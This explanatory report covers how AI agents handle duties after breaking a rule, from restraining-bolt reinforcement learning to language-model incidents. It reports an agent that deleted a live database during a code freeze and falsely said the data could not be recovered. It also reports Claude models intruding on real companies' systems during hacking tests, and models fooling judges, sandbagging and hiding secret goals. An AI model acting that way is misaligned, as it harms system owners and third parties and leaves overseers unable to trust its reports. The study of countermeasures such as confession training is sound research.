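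### Costs and priority levels

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses answer-set programming to attach a penalty to each violation. An answer-set program is a list of rules, and software called a solver finds consistent sets of conclusions that satisfy them, known as answer sets. Violating a hard constraint rules an answer set out, while violating a weak constraint only adds a penalty with a given weight and priority level. The solver minimizes the total penalty at the highest level first and uses lower levels only to break ties.

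Their patterns let us write Forrester's gentle murder with two weak constraints of weight 1 at the same level. One charges for any answer set that doesn't include the ban on killing. The other charges if you kill and the answer set doesn't include a duty to kill gently. A hard constraint also excludes any answer set in which you violate one of its own obligations, so a violated duty has to be left out and paid for:

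| What you do | Cost of omitting the ban | Cost of omitting the duty to kill gently | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't kill | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill gently | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kill brutally | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If we add the fact that you kill, the remaining option with the lowest penalty is to kill gently. No contradiction follows, partly because the program lacks the inheritance rule that turned a duty to kill gently into a duty to kill. But the chosen answer set doesn't include the ban on killing, and the violation appears only as a penalty, so anyone who wants to hold the killer to account has to check the penalties as well as the conclusions.

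In the public server case, suppose exposing the data has a weight of 3 and each clerical breach has a weight of 1. The secure route involves two clerical breaches, for a total of 2, so the supervisor chooses it. Four clerical breaches would outweigh the exposure, but if the company put the ban on exposing data at a higher level, no number of clerical breaches could outweigh it. The supervisor uses these weights only to compare violations with each other, so a high game score can't outweigh a violation, as it could outweigh a small penalty in training. The company still has to choose the weights, and the method requires it to rank every duty against every other.

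Hatschka and colleagues ran their program as a supervisor in the same Pac-Man game. Under the vegan rule, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games with their supervisor and 43 with the original, and their supervisor took about two-thirds as long. The speed advantage is real, but the difference in ghosts could be chance. They also report fewer violations under a "vegetarian" rule that protects only the blue ghost. But they compare their result with the original supervisor's preliminary run of 100 games. In its later run of 1,000 games, the original supervisor complied fully.

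A third set of rules made protecting the blue ghost the top priority. It also protected the orange ghost, but only until Pac-Man had eaten a ghost, after which Pac-Man had to stop for one move. In 1,000 games, the agent ate 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones, compared with 13 blue and 18 orange under the vegan rule. The priority probably helped protect the blue ghost, although the exception for orange ghosts accounts for some of the difference.

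### Constraints that switch off

Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, use hard constraints instead, and switch off a constraint when the program establishes that someone has violated it. They argue that people handle these paradoxes easily, so a formal solution should be simple too. In Chisholm's example, Jones must go unless the program establishes that he doesn't, while the two rules about telling his neighbours never switch off. The program accepts two of the four possibilities, whereas weak constraints would give each a cost:

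| What Jones does | Hard constraints that switch off | Cost with weak constraints of weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Goes and tells | accepted | 0 |
| Goes without telling | rejected | 1 |
| Stays and doesn't tell | accepted | 1 |
| Stays but tells | rejected | 2 |

Once we add that Jones stays at home, only the third possibility remains, so he ought to keep quiet. The four-line program gets this right, but before Jones decides, it treats going and staying quietly at home as equally acceptable. A specification for weak compliance has the same fault.

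If Jones stays at home and has already told his neighbours that he is coming, the program has no answer set, so it gives no advice about what he should do next. The author could make the duty to keep quiet switch off too, as Gupta and colleagues do in an example where the duty to return a borrowed car by noon switches off if the borrower falls ill. But the program then treats Jones the same way as the borrower, even though only the borrower has an excuse.

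## Training with a separate penalty for each duty

In the merchant's earlier training, fighting the bandits and handing over the goods carried the same penalty, because the penalty depended only on whether an action broke some norm. If each norm has its own penalty, the merchant is penalized once for entering a dangerous area and again if it fights there. Fighting then carries a larger total penalty than handing over the goods, so the merchant still has a reason to avoid it after the first breach.

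*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) turned this idea into a training method called the normative restraining bolt. It adapts a method for safe reinforcement learning from *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019). The earlier method is named after a device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars.

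### How a restraining bolt works

A restraining bolt adds to the reward an agent already gets from its task. A designer writes formulas in a version of linear temporal logic for finite traces and attaches a reward to each. Software turns each formula into an automaton, which reads the trace as the agent acts. The agent receives that formula's reward whenever the trace so far makes the formula true.

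The agent also observes the current state of every automaton. De Giacomo and colleagues explain that without this information it couldn't act differently at different stages of a task. In one of their examples, a robot at a party must serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack. If it sees only the guests and the trays, it can't tell whom it has already served.

The database agent has the same problem, because a missing table looks the same whether or not the agent had approval to delete it. An automaton for rule 2 would be in a "restoration due" state only after an unapproved deletion, so an agent that observes the automaton's state can restore the table if the deletion was unapproved and leave it deleted otherwise.

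Once the agent observes the automaton states, ordinary reinforcement learning works, because the reward again depends only on the current state and action. Unlike the normative supervisor, this method doesn't need a theorem prover during training, because the software can look up each automaton's next state in a table.

### Why rewarding compliance makes an agent stall

The original method rewards an agent for making a formula true. The formula for the conditional duty "if p, then q is obligatory" is G(p → q), which is true for as long as p is false. The agent therefore collects the reward at every step where the duty doesn't apply, and it can collect more by making the task last longer. Neufeld and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where agents got stuck in cycles.

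They show the problem with a small map that contains one dangerous area, a rock and a tree. The merchant starts in the dangerous area. It earns 50 points for extracting ore or wood and 100 for each item it delivers to the market. A norm forbids taking wood, and the merchant gets a reward of r at every step where it complies. Three plans matter:

| Plan | What the merchant does | Steps that earn r |
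|---|---|---|
| Obey | delivers ore and leaves the tree alone | 10 |
| Disobey | delivers both ore and wood | 9 |
| Stall | keeps trying to escape from the bandits, which never works, until it takes a 50-point loss | 15 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 90% of its face value, a reward two steps away 81%, and so on. For obeying to beat disobeying, r must be worth more than the wood, which brings 50 points at once and 100 more six steps later. So r must exceed 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or 103.14. For obeying to beat stalling, the five extra rewards from stalling must be worth less than the ore and the avoided loss, which requires r to be below 59.99. No value of r meets both conditions. A different discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the main task.

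Suppose the merchant instead loses r points whenever it takes wood, and gets nothing for complying. The penalty must still exceed 103.14 to make taking wood unprofitable, but it no longer has an upper limit. Stalling earns nothing and ends in a loss, so its discounted value is about −10, while obeying is worth about 75.

### Obligation and sanction

Neufeld and colleagues trace this reversal to Alan Ross Anderson, who proposed in 1958 that we can define obligation by what happens when someone fails to fulfil it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the definition as follows, with □ for "necessarily" and s for "someone is liable to a sanction":

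Op means □(¬p → s)

On Anderson's definition, p is obligatory if failing to do p necessarily makes the agent liable to a sanction. He also assumed that this liability isn't inevitable, since otherwise everything would be obligatory. Stig Kanger independently defined the obligatory as whatever must be true if all normative demands are met, which is nearly equivalent.

Philosophers have asked whether the definition is circular, because "liable to a sanction" may just mean that others are permitted to punish. That doesn't matter for training, where the sanction is a number. A different weakness does matter. Everything that standard deontic logic proves also follows from Anderson's definition, including the results that cause trouble for secondary duties. Write rule 1 for the database agent as □(d → s), where d stands for an unapproved deletion and r, from here on, for restoring the records in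 time. Then two further statements follow:

- □((d ∧ ¬r) → s): deleting without restoring brings the sanction.
- □((d ∧ r) → s): deleting and restoring brings the sanction too.

If there is only one sanction, an agent that has deleted the records has already incurred it and gains nothing by restoring them. The solution is to give each rule its own sanction. Suppose rule 1 is □(d → s₁) and rule 2 is □((d ∧ ¬r) → s₂), where d means the agent deletes the records and r means it restores them. Neither rule follows from the other, and an agent that has incurred s₁ can still avoid s₂ by restoring the records.

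A normative restraining bolt does this with numbers. Each norm has a violation specification, a formula that becomes true when someone violates the norm, and a penalty. To get the specification, the designer negates the formula for compliance, so G(p → q) becomes F(p ∧ ¬q). With h for "the hour is up", a company might write its rules this way:

| Rule | Violation specification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
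| 1 | Fd: the agent deletes records without approval | 50 |
| 2 | F(d ∧ (¬r U h)): it does so and doesn't restore them before the hour is up | 100 |
| 3 | it violates rule 2 and then sends the owner no notice within ten minutes | 200 |

The total penalty is 0 for trace A, 50 for trace B, 150 for trace C and 350 for trace D. Any positive penalties would give the same order, because each trace after A contains all the violations of the one before it and one more.

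To make an exception to a general prohibition, the designer adds a reward that cancels the penalty. In one test, the merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but got 100 back if it had no wood yet, and it learned to take wood exactly once. An agent acting under an exception therefore ends up with no net penalty, whereas one that fulfils a secondary duty still incurs the penalty for the original breach. Similarly, a seaside fence is permitted, but a white fence inland still violates the rule against fences.

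### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant a penalty of 5 for being in a dangerous area and 120 for not handing over its goods when bandits attacked there. They also made it keep moving towards the market, so it couldn't avoid the first dangerous area by staying at home.

Without norms, the merchant took the route with the most resources and fought in the dangerous areas. After 5,000 rounds of training with the penalties, it handed over its goods in the dangerous area it couldn't avoid, then took a safer, less profitable route around the second dangerous area. The researchers wanted this behaviour, but couldn't produce it by specifying either full or weak compliance.

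The penalty for fighting has to be large because a merchant that hands over its goods loses what it could have earned at the market and also incurs a penalty for unloading anywhere else.

The result depends on resetting each automaton after a violation. The formula "the merchant is eventually in danger" stays true forever once the merchant has been in danger. Without a reset, the automaton would remain in its final state, and the merchant would receive the penalty whether or not it entered the second dangerous area. Neufeld and colleagues note that the merchant would then have ignored the primary duty there. It would also have kept receiving penalties after it had stopped doing anything wrong.

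How the automaton resets depends on the type of obligation. For a punctual or achievement obligation, it returns to its starting state. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state just before the violation, so the agent receives a penalty for each further step until it complies again.

Unlike resetting a shield's automaton, this doesn't erase the breach, because rule 2 has its own automaton. After an unapproved deletion, the automaton for rule 1 can penalize the next one, while the automaton for rule 2 still records that the agent must restore what it deleted.

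### Computing the penalties

The researchers found the numbers 5 and 120 by trial and error. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes this tuning as unwieldy, especially when norms conflict. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) replaces the trial and error with a calculation. In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), an agent has several goals and separately estimates how well it will do on each.

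In their ordered version, the designer ranks the norms instead of choosing penalties. The method then works as follows:

1. It treats violating each norm as rarely as possible as a separate objective, and the agent's task as one more.
2. It finds every policy that would be best for some set of positive penalties.
3. Among these, it picks the policy with the fewest violations of the top norm, using the next norm to break ties, and so on down the ranking.
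4. It calculates the smallest penalties that make this policy the most rewarding one, and trains the agent with them.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy that is best under these penalties respects the ranking. If the norms never conflict, some policy also minimises violations of every norm at once. Both results discount later violations, however. At a discount factor of 0.9, two violations ten steps from now count for about 0.7 of a violation today, so a policy that meets the guarantee may commit two violations later to avoid one now.

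For the pacifist merchant, the method calculated penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, and the merchant behaved as before. In another test, the merchant's top priority was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to avoid danger. It circled near its home until time ran out when it had only the ban on danger, but with both norms it went through the first dangerous area, avoided the second and arrived on time.

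The penalties in that test were 15.5 for arriving late and 57.5 for entering danger, so the more important norm had the smaller penalty. This is probably because the merchant already had a reason to go to the market, where it sells its goods, whereas the penalty for entering danger had to outweigh the extra profit from a dangerous route. The size of a penalty therefore depends on what the agent would gain by violating the norm, and doesn't show how much the norm matters.

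Separate estimates also make the norms easier to change. In a third test, a permission to take wood took effect after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and took no more after that. When a norm changes, the designer may have to recalculate the penalties but doesn't have to repeat the search for policies.

That search requires the most computation. For the two conflicting norms on this small map, it took about two and a half hours on one processor core and needed a machine with up to 256 GB of memory. The number of policies it may have to consider grows exponentially with the number of states, and each extra norm multiplies the number of states.

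### Stopping after eating a ghost

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) combines restraining bolts with neural networks to handle larger problems. It uses two standard training methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly.

They also gave up the strict ranking. If a self-driving car's top priority is to avoid collisions, and there is no risk of one in the garage, a strict ranking keeps the car parked forever. Instead, they scored policies with a formula in which each rank counts ten times as much as the one below it, so a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a tiny loss on a major one. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 and kept the one whose policies scored best.

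The most relevant test used the game Pac-Man with three norms. Pac-Man had to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. It also had a duty not to eat ghosts, which ranked lower. If it ate one, it had to stop for a move. Since the first two norms conflict, Pac-Man couldn't comply with everything, and the duty to stop applied in nearly every game. The researchers trained 20 agents with each method and tested each agent on 10,000 games:

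| Agent | Ghosts eaten per game | Failures to stop per game | Games without an early ghost | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no norms | 3.64 | 3.39 | 73% | 85% |
| PPO, three norms | 1.10 | 0.0032 | 3% | 90% |
| DQN, three norms | 0.86 | 0 | 12% | 77% |

The PPO agent with norms failed to stop about once in 310 games. This drop is partly because it ate fewer ghosts, but mostly because it almost always stopped after eating one. It failed to stop after 0.3% of the ghosts it ate, compared with 93% for the agent without norms. It ate close to one ghost per game, the number it needed to satisfy the top norm. This is much stronger evidence than the supervisor's correct answer in a single Pac-Man position.

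Still, stopping is an easy duty to fulfil. Pac-Man loses one point and perhaps some safety, whereas the merchant had to give up everything it was carrying. The merchant test shows that an agent can learn a repair that requires a large sacrifice, but the test used only one small map.

The method also needs accurate labels for what happens, such as which ghost Pac-Man ate or whether a deletion had approval. Neufeld and colleagues warn that wrong labels would lead to undeserved or missing penalties. When the agents learned from images of the game, training failed for every set of norms that contained a conflict, including the one with the duty to stop. The penalty for not eating a ghost arrives long after the agent could have eaten one, so the agent has trouble connecting the penalty to the missed chance.

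Penalties worked much less well in *NormGym* (2026), where agents had to work out an unstated norm, partly from sanctions they could observe. Without penalties, two kinds of DQN agent completed the task in 100% and 98% of runs on a familiar layout, but they both completed the task and complied with the norm in only 7% and 9% of runs. With penalties of 20 for breaking the norm and 5 for collisions, the agents completed the task in only 11% and 16% of runs, and the share of runs in which they did both rose only to 8% and 13%.

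The agents with penalties often waited, which may explain why they completed so few tasks. Agents can therefore stall again even when nobody rewards compliance. An agent that can't tell which actions will lose it points may do best by not acting.

### Testing a policy from the wrong side of a rule

Because a well-trained agent rarely breaks its primary duties, a tester has to put it in breach deliberately. The method in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which put a drone off course to see whether it had a duty to return, needs a model of the environment and has three steps:

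1. Find the agent's best policy, and remove from the model every action that this policy doesn't take.
2. Find the states that the agent could reach by violating the primary duty.
3. Starting from each of these states, use a model checker to calculate whether the policy fulfils the secondary duty with the required probability.

Checking a single obligation took about 20 to 25 seconds on a model with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, so the method isn't limited to toy examples.

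For the database agent, a tester would start the policy at 14:01 with 200 records missing and calculate the probability that it restores them by 15:00. If the company trained the agent with a restraining bolt, the tester must also put the automaton for rule 2 in its "restoration due" state. Otherwise the deletion would look approved to the agent, and restoring nothing would be correct.

In this logic, an agent ought to do whatever all its best policies guarantee. The check therefore shows what the rewards lead the agent to do, not whether the rewards are right. If the company had accidentally made wiping the backups the most rewarding response to a deletion, the agent would have a "duty" to wipe them.

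The same paper contains a warning about training behind a shield. In randomly generated mazes, agents had to avoid coins with a probability of at least 0.75, although coins earned them points. A shield blocked them from taking any, and they learned only from their rewards. Without the shield, their policies would have avoided the coins less than 20% of the time on average. An agent that never experiences a breach would presumably learn little about repairing one. A company that wants its agent to restore records should therefore include some unapproved deletions in the agent's training.

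The paper argues for explicit obligations over adjusted rewards, because balancing rewards becomes more arbitrary as moral conflicts multiply. In its method, the program adjusts the policy directly, making it more likely to meet the obligation whenever that probability is too low, and otherwise making it earn more reward. For a drone that had to avoid a playground with a probability of 0.75, this reduced the expected reward from 142 to almost 120. The designer sets the acceptable risk openly instead of choosing a penalty and hoping it produces that risk.

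### When breaking the rule pays

A penalty reduces the reward for a breach, but it doesn't rule the breach out. Suppose the database agent gains 30 points by deleting a table without approval, because this lets it finish an urgent job sooner. The penalty is 20 points for the deletion and 100 for not restoring the table afterwards, and the work of restoring it reduces the reward by 5. Ignoring discounting, the agent's best plan is to delete the table and then restore it, for a net gain of 5 points.

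Increasing the penalty for not restoring to 1,000 points would change nothing, because the agent never incurs it. In general, a breach increases the agent's total reward if the gain is greater than the penalty for the breach plus either the reward lost by repairing or the penalty for not repairing, whichever is smaller. The company has to raise the penalty for the deletion itself, and the less reward the agent loses by repairing, the higher that penalty must be.

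The merchant's calculated penalties seem to show this effect. The ban on dangerous areas needed a penalty of only 2.9 when the merchant also had to hand over its goods there, but 57.5 when it didn't. The two tests differ in other ways, but the gap is probably because losing the goods is already a strong deterrent. If a designer later let the merchant keep half its goods, a penalty of 2.9 might no longer keep it out of dangerous areas. So changing a secondary duty can weaken the primary one, even if the primary duty's penalty stays the same.

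Delay also weakens penalties. The penalty for violating rule 2 arrives an hour after the deletion. If each step lasts a minute and the discount factor is 0.9, a 1,000-point penalty with that delay counts for less than 2 points when the agent decides whether to delete. With a factor of 0.999, it counts for about 940. A company with long deadlines therefore needs a discount factor close to 1, or a small penalty for every minute the records are missing.

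Penalties also apply only to what the formulas describe, which allows norm avoidance, the subject of *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025). If the violation specification for rule 1 mentions only deletion, an agent could overwrite the records with blanks. It would receive no penalty and, since it deleted nothing, would have no duty to restore them. Alcaraz adds that trial-and-error training doesn't guarantee exactly what an agent has learned, so a designer may not discover such a loophole until the agent uses it.

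The opposite problem arises when the company would have wanted the agent to break the rule. Suppose the agent finds customer records on a public server and can't reach anyone who could approve deleting them. Unless someone foresaw the case and wrote an exception, the agent receives the full penalty for deleting them. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) proposes a version of the restraining bolt that permits a violation when the values behind the norm justify it. Rule 1 exists to protect customers' data, and deleting the exposed copy does that better than leaving it online.

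## What language-model agents do after a breach

The merchant's and Pac-Man's rules were formulas, with a number attached to each violation. Language-model agents usually get their rules in ordinary language, such as an instruction not to change a database without approval, and they often work on systems that people depend on. When such an agent breaks a rule, it may have three secondary duties: to stop, to repair the damage and to report what it did. It can fulfil any one of these without the others, so we need separate evidence on each.

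### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. A code freeze was in force, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

The table sets out what happened, using the secondary duties that a database owner would normally expect:

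| What the agent did | Duty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the database during the freeze | primary: change nothing without approval | violated |
| Admitted, when questioned, that it had run unauthorized commands | secondary: report the breach | fulfilled, but only on request |
| Told Lemkin that it was impossible to roll the database back | secondary: report the damage accurately | violated |
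| Left Lemkin to recover the data himself | secondary: restore the data | violated |
| Broke the code freeze again on 20 July | primary, still in force: change nothing | violated |

The agent was more accurate about its own fault than about the damage. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, though that explanation is text from a language model and so isn't good evidence of the cause. The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that, according to Replit's own documentation, a rollback would reverse database changes.

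The mistake about recovery could have done more harm than the deletion. Impossibility is a standard excuse for not restoring something, so an agent that wrongly declares a repair impossible excuses itself from making it and discourages anyone else from trying. Lemkin couldn't tell whether the agent had made the claim up or didn't know about the rollback. Either way, it should have checked the documentation first.

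Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. He said the company was separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system.

### Four intrusions by Claude models

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

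The primary duty here is not to break into other people's systems without authorization. The false statement in the prompt gave the models a partial excuse, and so did its failure to specify which systems they could attack. That excuse weakened as the models found evidence that the systems were real, and their behaviour from then on is a test of whether they stop:

| Model | What it did to real systems | What it did after evidence that they were real |
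|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | downloaded a company's user data and, in at least one run, deleted an account | recognized that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | explained the evidence away and was preparing another package when the session ended |
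| Internal research model | broke into a company's system, downloaded files and inserted a remote-control script | decided at first that the internet was a replica, but later recognized a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | took control of a third party's machine and collected passwords | briefly considered that the machine might be unrelated, then continued until its token budget ran out |

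One of the four models stopped because it recognized that its target was real. Anthropic doesn't describe any of them trying to repair the damage or warn anyone. It also found no attempt to hide evidence, but leaving a record doesn't fulfil a duty to report.

Anthropic itself notified the affected organizations on 27 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had begun reviewing old transcripts on 23 July and identified the first three incidents the next day. The earliest of these dated from April. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

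### How reliably the models stop

In July, Anthropic said the behaviour it most wanted to see was a model recognizing that a target was real and stopping without being prompted. Only the research model, the newest of the three then under review, had done this. Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better.

Later experiments suggest that the research model's decision to stop was lucky. Anthropic replayed the transcript many times from the point where the model had recognized the company, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. When the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it stopped every time.

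Evidence affected Mythos 5's actions even less. At one decision point, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it said the system might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions did not change significantly. A single line stating clearly that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

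Reminders also wore off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays after a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, but in 40% when the message came three turns earlier. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so its behavior depended on authorization. It acted against the target in about 69% of unmodified replays, 23% when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and none when the user's message forbade it.

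These results show a practical weakness in factual detachment. An agent that doesn't accept that it has breached a rule has no reason to stop, repair or report. Mythos 5 also became less likely to accept this as it continued. Shortly after committing to upload the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions, but by the time it published the package, that figure was close to zero.

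An agent also needs a way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times during the run, but another configuration error kept the command from working. In a separate experiment, Anthropic told the research model that it could end an impossible task without a penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone. A working exit is probably one of the easiest safeguards to provide, though it helps only if the agent recognizes that it should stop.

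Anthropic also trains models to stop, using tasks with a real obstacle where the only way to earn the reward is to accept failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. Its newer model, Mythos 5.1, stopped in about 14% of replays from the point where the research model had recognized the company, which is low but was the highest rate of the nine models tested. The replays are an imperfect test of the eight models that had to continue from actions they hadn't chosen.

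### Rewarding disclosure separately

When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 during replays whether its actions might cause real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers. This rose to 27% when Anthropic added that the operators wouldn't read the answer. The effect is modest, but it suggests that the model is less open when an admission might have consequences.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method that removes one such consequence, a lower reward. OpenAI tested it on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. It works as follows:

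1. The model answers the user and receives its usual reward for the answer.
2. A system message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone.
4. The score for the confession never changes the reward for the answer.

Under confession training, a model that cheated keeps whatever reward it earned by cheating and earns more by admitting it. A model that followed its instructions can earn the same extra reward by accurately reporting that it did, so it gains nothing by breaking a rule just to confess. Like a restraining bolt, confession training scores the secondary duty separately. A restraining bolt also penalizes the original breach, whereas confession training leaves any penalty to the ordinary reward.

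In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations. The figure also doesn't show how much the training helped, since an untrained model might confess to many of the same violations.

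A second experiment gives better evidence that the separate reward works. OpenAI trained a model to write sentences of specified lengths, using a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge by putting false word counts after its sentences. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

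Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this with a calculation. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, cheating earns more reward on average. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest one is easy to write and verify, because the model only has to point to what it did. Confessing honestly therefore earns more reward than confessing falsely, as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

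When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to admit that it had failed to follow an instruction. The exception was a test in which models could deliberately score badly to avoid a rule that would prevent their deployment. In many of its confessions, the trained model admitted that its answers were wrong but not why it had given them.

Most failures to confess happened when the model was confused about the instructions or didn't realize it had made a mistake. This is a serious limitation for cases like the intrusions. If Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation, it could have given an honest confession that left out the most important fact.

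Li, Phuong and Tan (*Spilling the Beans*, 2025) tested whether a model that learns to admit small errors will also admit serious ones. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. They then gave it longer tasks with a second goal that it was told to keep confidential, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more.

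Without the training, the model never admitted to having a secret goal. After the training, it nearly always did, and it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases where there was none. The combined detection score rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. These admissions aren't quite reports of a breach, because the model disclosed its instructions whether or not it had carried them out. It also pursued the secret goals as successfully as before.

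In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool while they misbehave. The training reduced the share of test runs in which GPT-4.1 misbehaved successfully without being detected from 56% to 6%.

Disclosure training worked well in these tests, at least when the model could identify what it had done. But it doesn't prevent the breach, as OpenAI acknowledges, and it doesn't repair anything. The model also discloses the breach to its supervisor, who may not be the person it harmed.

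### Undoing the damage

MENTOR and HALO deal with actions before they happen, whereas repair needs tools that work afterwards. The simplest is a rollback, which returns a system to a saved earlier state. Replit's version discards everything that changed after the saved point, including the user's edits and the agent's conversation history. If our database agent restored a 13:59 checkpoint this way, it would recover the 200 deleted records but lose any approved changes made since then and its record of the deletion. The company should therefore keep a log that the rollback can't erase. Otherwise, the agent could fulfil its duty to restore the records and then be unable to report that it had deleted them.

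A rollback works only on systems the company controls. If the agent has charged a customer's card or booked a flight, it needs a compensating transaction, such as a refund or a cancellation. This is a new action that offsets the first. The original action still happened, and cancelling may cost money, so someone has to decide in advance which compensations the agent may carry out without approval.

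Some effects of a breach can't be undone. The Python package index removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. The security company could change its leaked passwords, but nobody could undo the model's access to its database. In such cases, an agent can only limit further damage and tell the people affected. An agent should therefore be most careful before it publishes something, sends a message or copies private data.

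Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, propose a general system for handling errors in language-model agents. From a review of 55 studies, they compiled a list of 36 types of "exception", such as an unavailable tool, a conflicting goal or an outdated memory. When an exception occurs, SHIELDA classifies it and selects a ready-made response, which can have three parts:

- Local handling deals with the immediate error.
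- Flow control decides how the task should continue.
- State recovery brings the system back to a usable condition.

If the first response fails, SHIELDA can escalate the problem. It also tries to trace an error back to the reasoning that caused it, so the agent doesn't repeat a bad plan. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this in a case study of one coding agent.

SHIELDA would be useful for carrying out a repair, but it may never start one, because an exception usually means that something didn't work, and an unapproved deletion can run without error. Its closest exception type is probably "role violation", which concerns agents that work with other agents. To use SHIELDA for secondary duties, a company would have to add broken rules as a type of exception and connect a compliance checker to detect them.

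Repair also requires knowing what state the system is in. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, built a system for agents that control physical devices, which separates three situations that can look alike. In their example, an agent must open a cabinet, put an object inside and close it again:

| Situation | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| It tried to open the cabinet, and a check shows that this failed | try again, if the rules for the device allow it |
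| It opened the cabinet, but the cabinet has since closed | open it again, as a repair |
| It tried to put the object inside, but can't tell whether this worked | look for evidence before doing anything else |

In simulated household tasks, agents using the system made all three needed repairs and never improperly repeated an action when evidence was missing. Similarly, if our database agent's command to restore the table times out, the agent should check whether the records are back before running the command again or telling the owner they are lost.

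### Tests of reasoning about secondary duties

An agent that accepts the facts still has to work out what it owes. *DeonticBench* (2026) uses 6,232 tasks to test how well language models apply legal rules and policies. Every model struggled with the hard subsets, and more reasoning effort didn't consistently help. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a test that compares reasoning about obligations with reasoning about knowledge and checks for biases psychologists have found in people. Both tests cover rules in general, so a good score on either wouldn't show that a model can handle a breach.

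*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* comes closer, because it pairs language models with logics designed for secondary duties. A model translates a short argument into formulas, and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. If the proof fails, the model sees where it failed and revises the explanation, up to three times. The researchers tried this on 103 arguments with GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, both now well out of date:

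| Logic | Valid explanations, GPT-4o | Valid explanations, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic, with no built-in "ought" | 40% | 43% |
| Standard deontic logic | 78% | 77% |
| System E, which ranks worlds | 51% | 60% |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | 75% | 61% |

Carmo and Jones's logic had the shortest average solving time, but it was harder to write correctly. Syntax errors appeared in 19% of DeepSeek's formalizations in this logic, compared with 8% in standard deontic logic. It was also the only one of the four logics to succeed on an argument about a feverish patient who refuses a life-saving treatment. GPT-4o expressed the reasons for and against treatment as conditional obligations, and the logic's limited form of factual detachment then gave an unconditional duty to treat.

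Standard deontic logic ranked first on the test even though it can't consistently represent Chisholm's four sentences. This is probably because the test hardly requires it to represent them. Some of the test's arguments involve factual or deontic detachment, but none of its categories covers duties that follow a violation.

A test with such a category would also have to check how the prover reached each answer, because the researchers used the 2013 version of Carmo and Jones's logic, which is prone to deontic explosion.

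## Whether repair settles a breach, and who owes it

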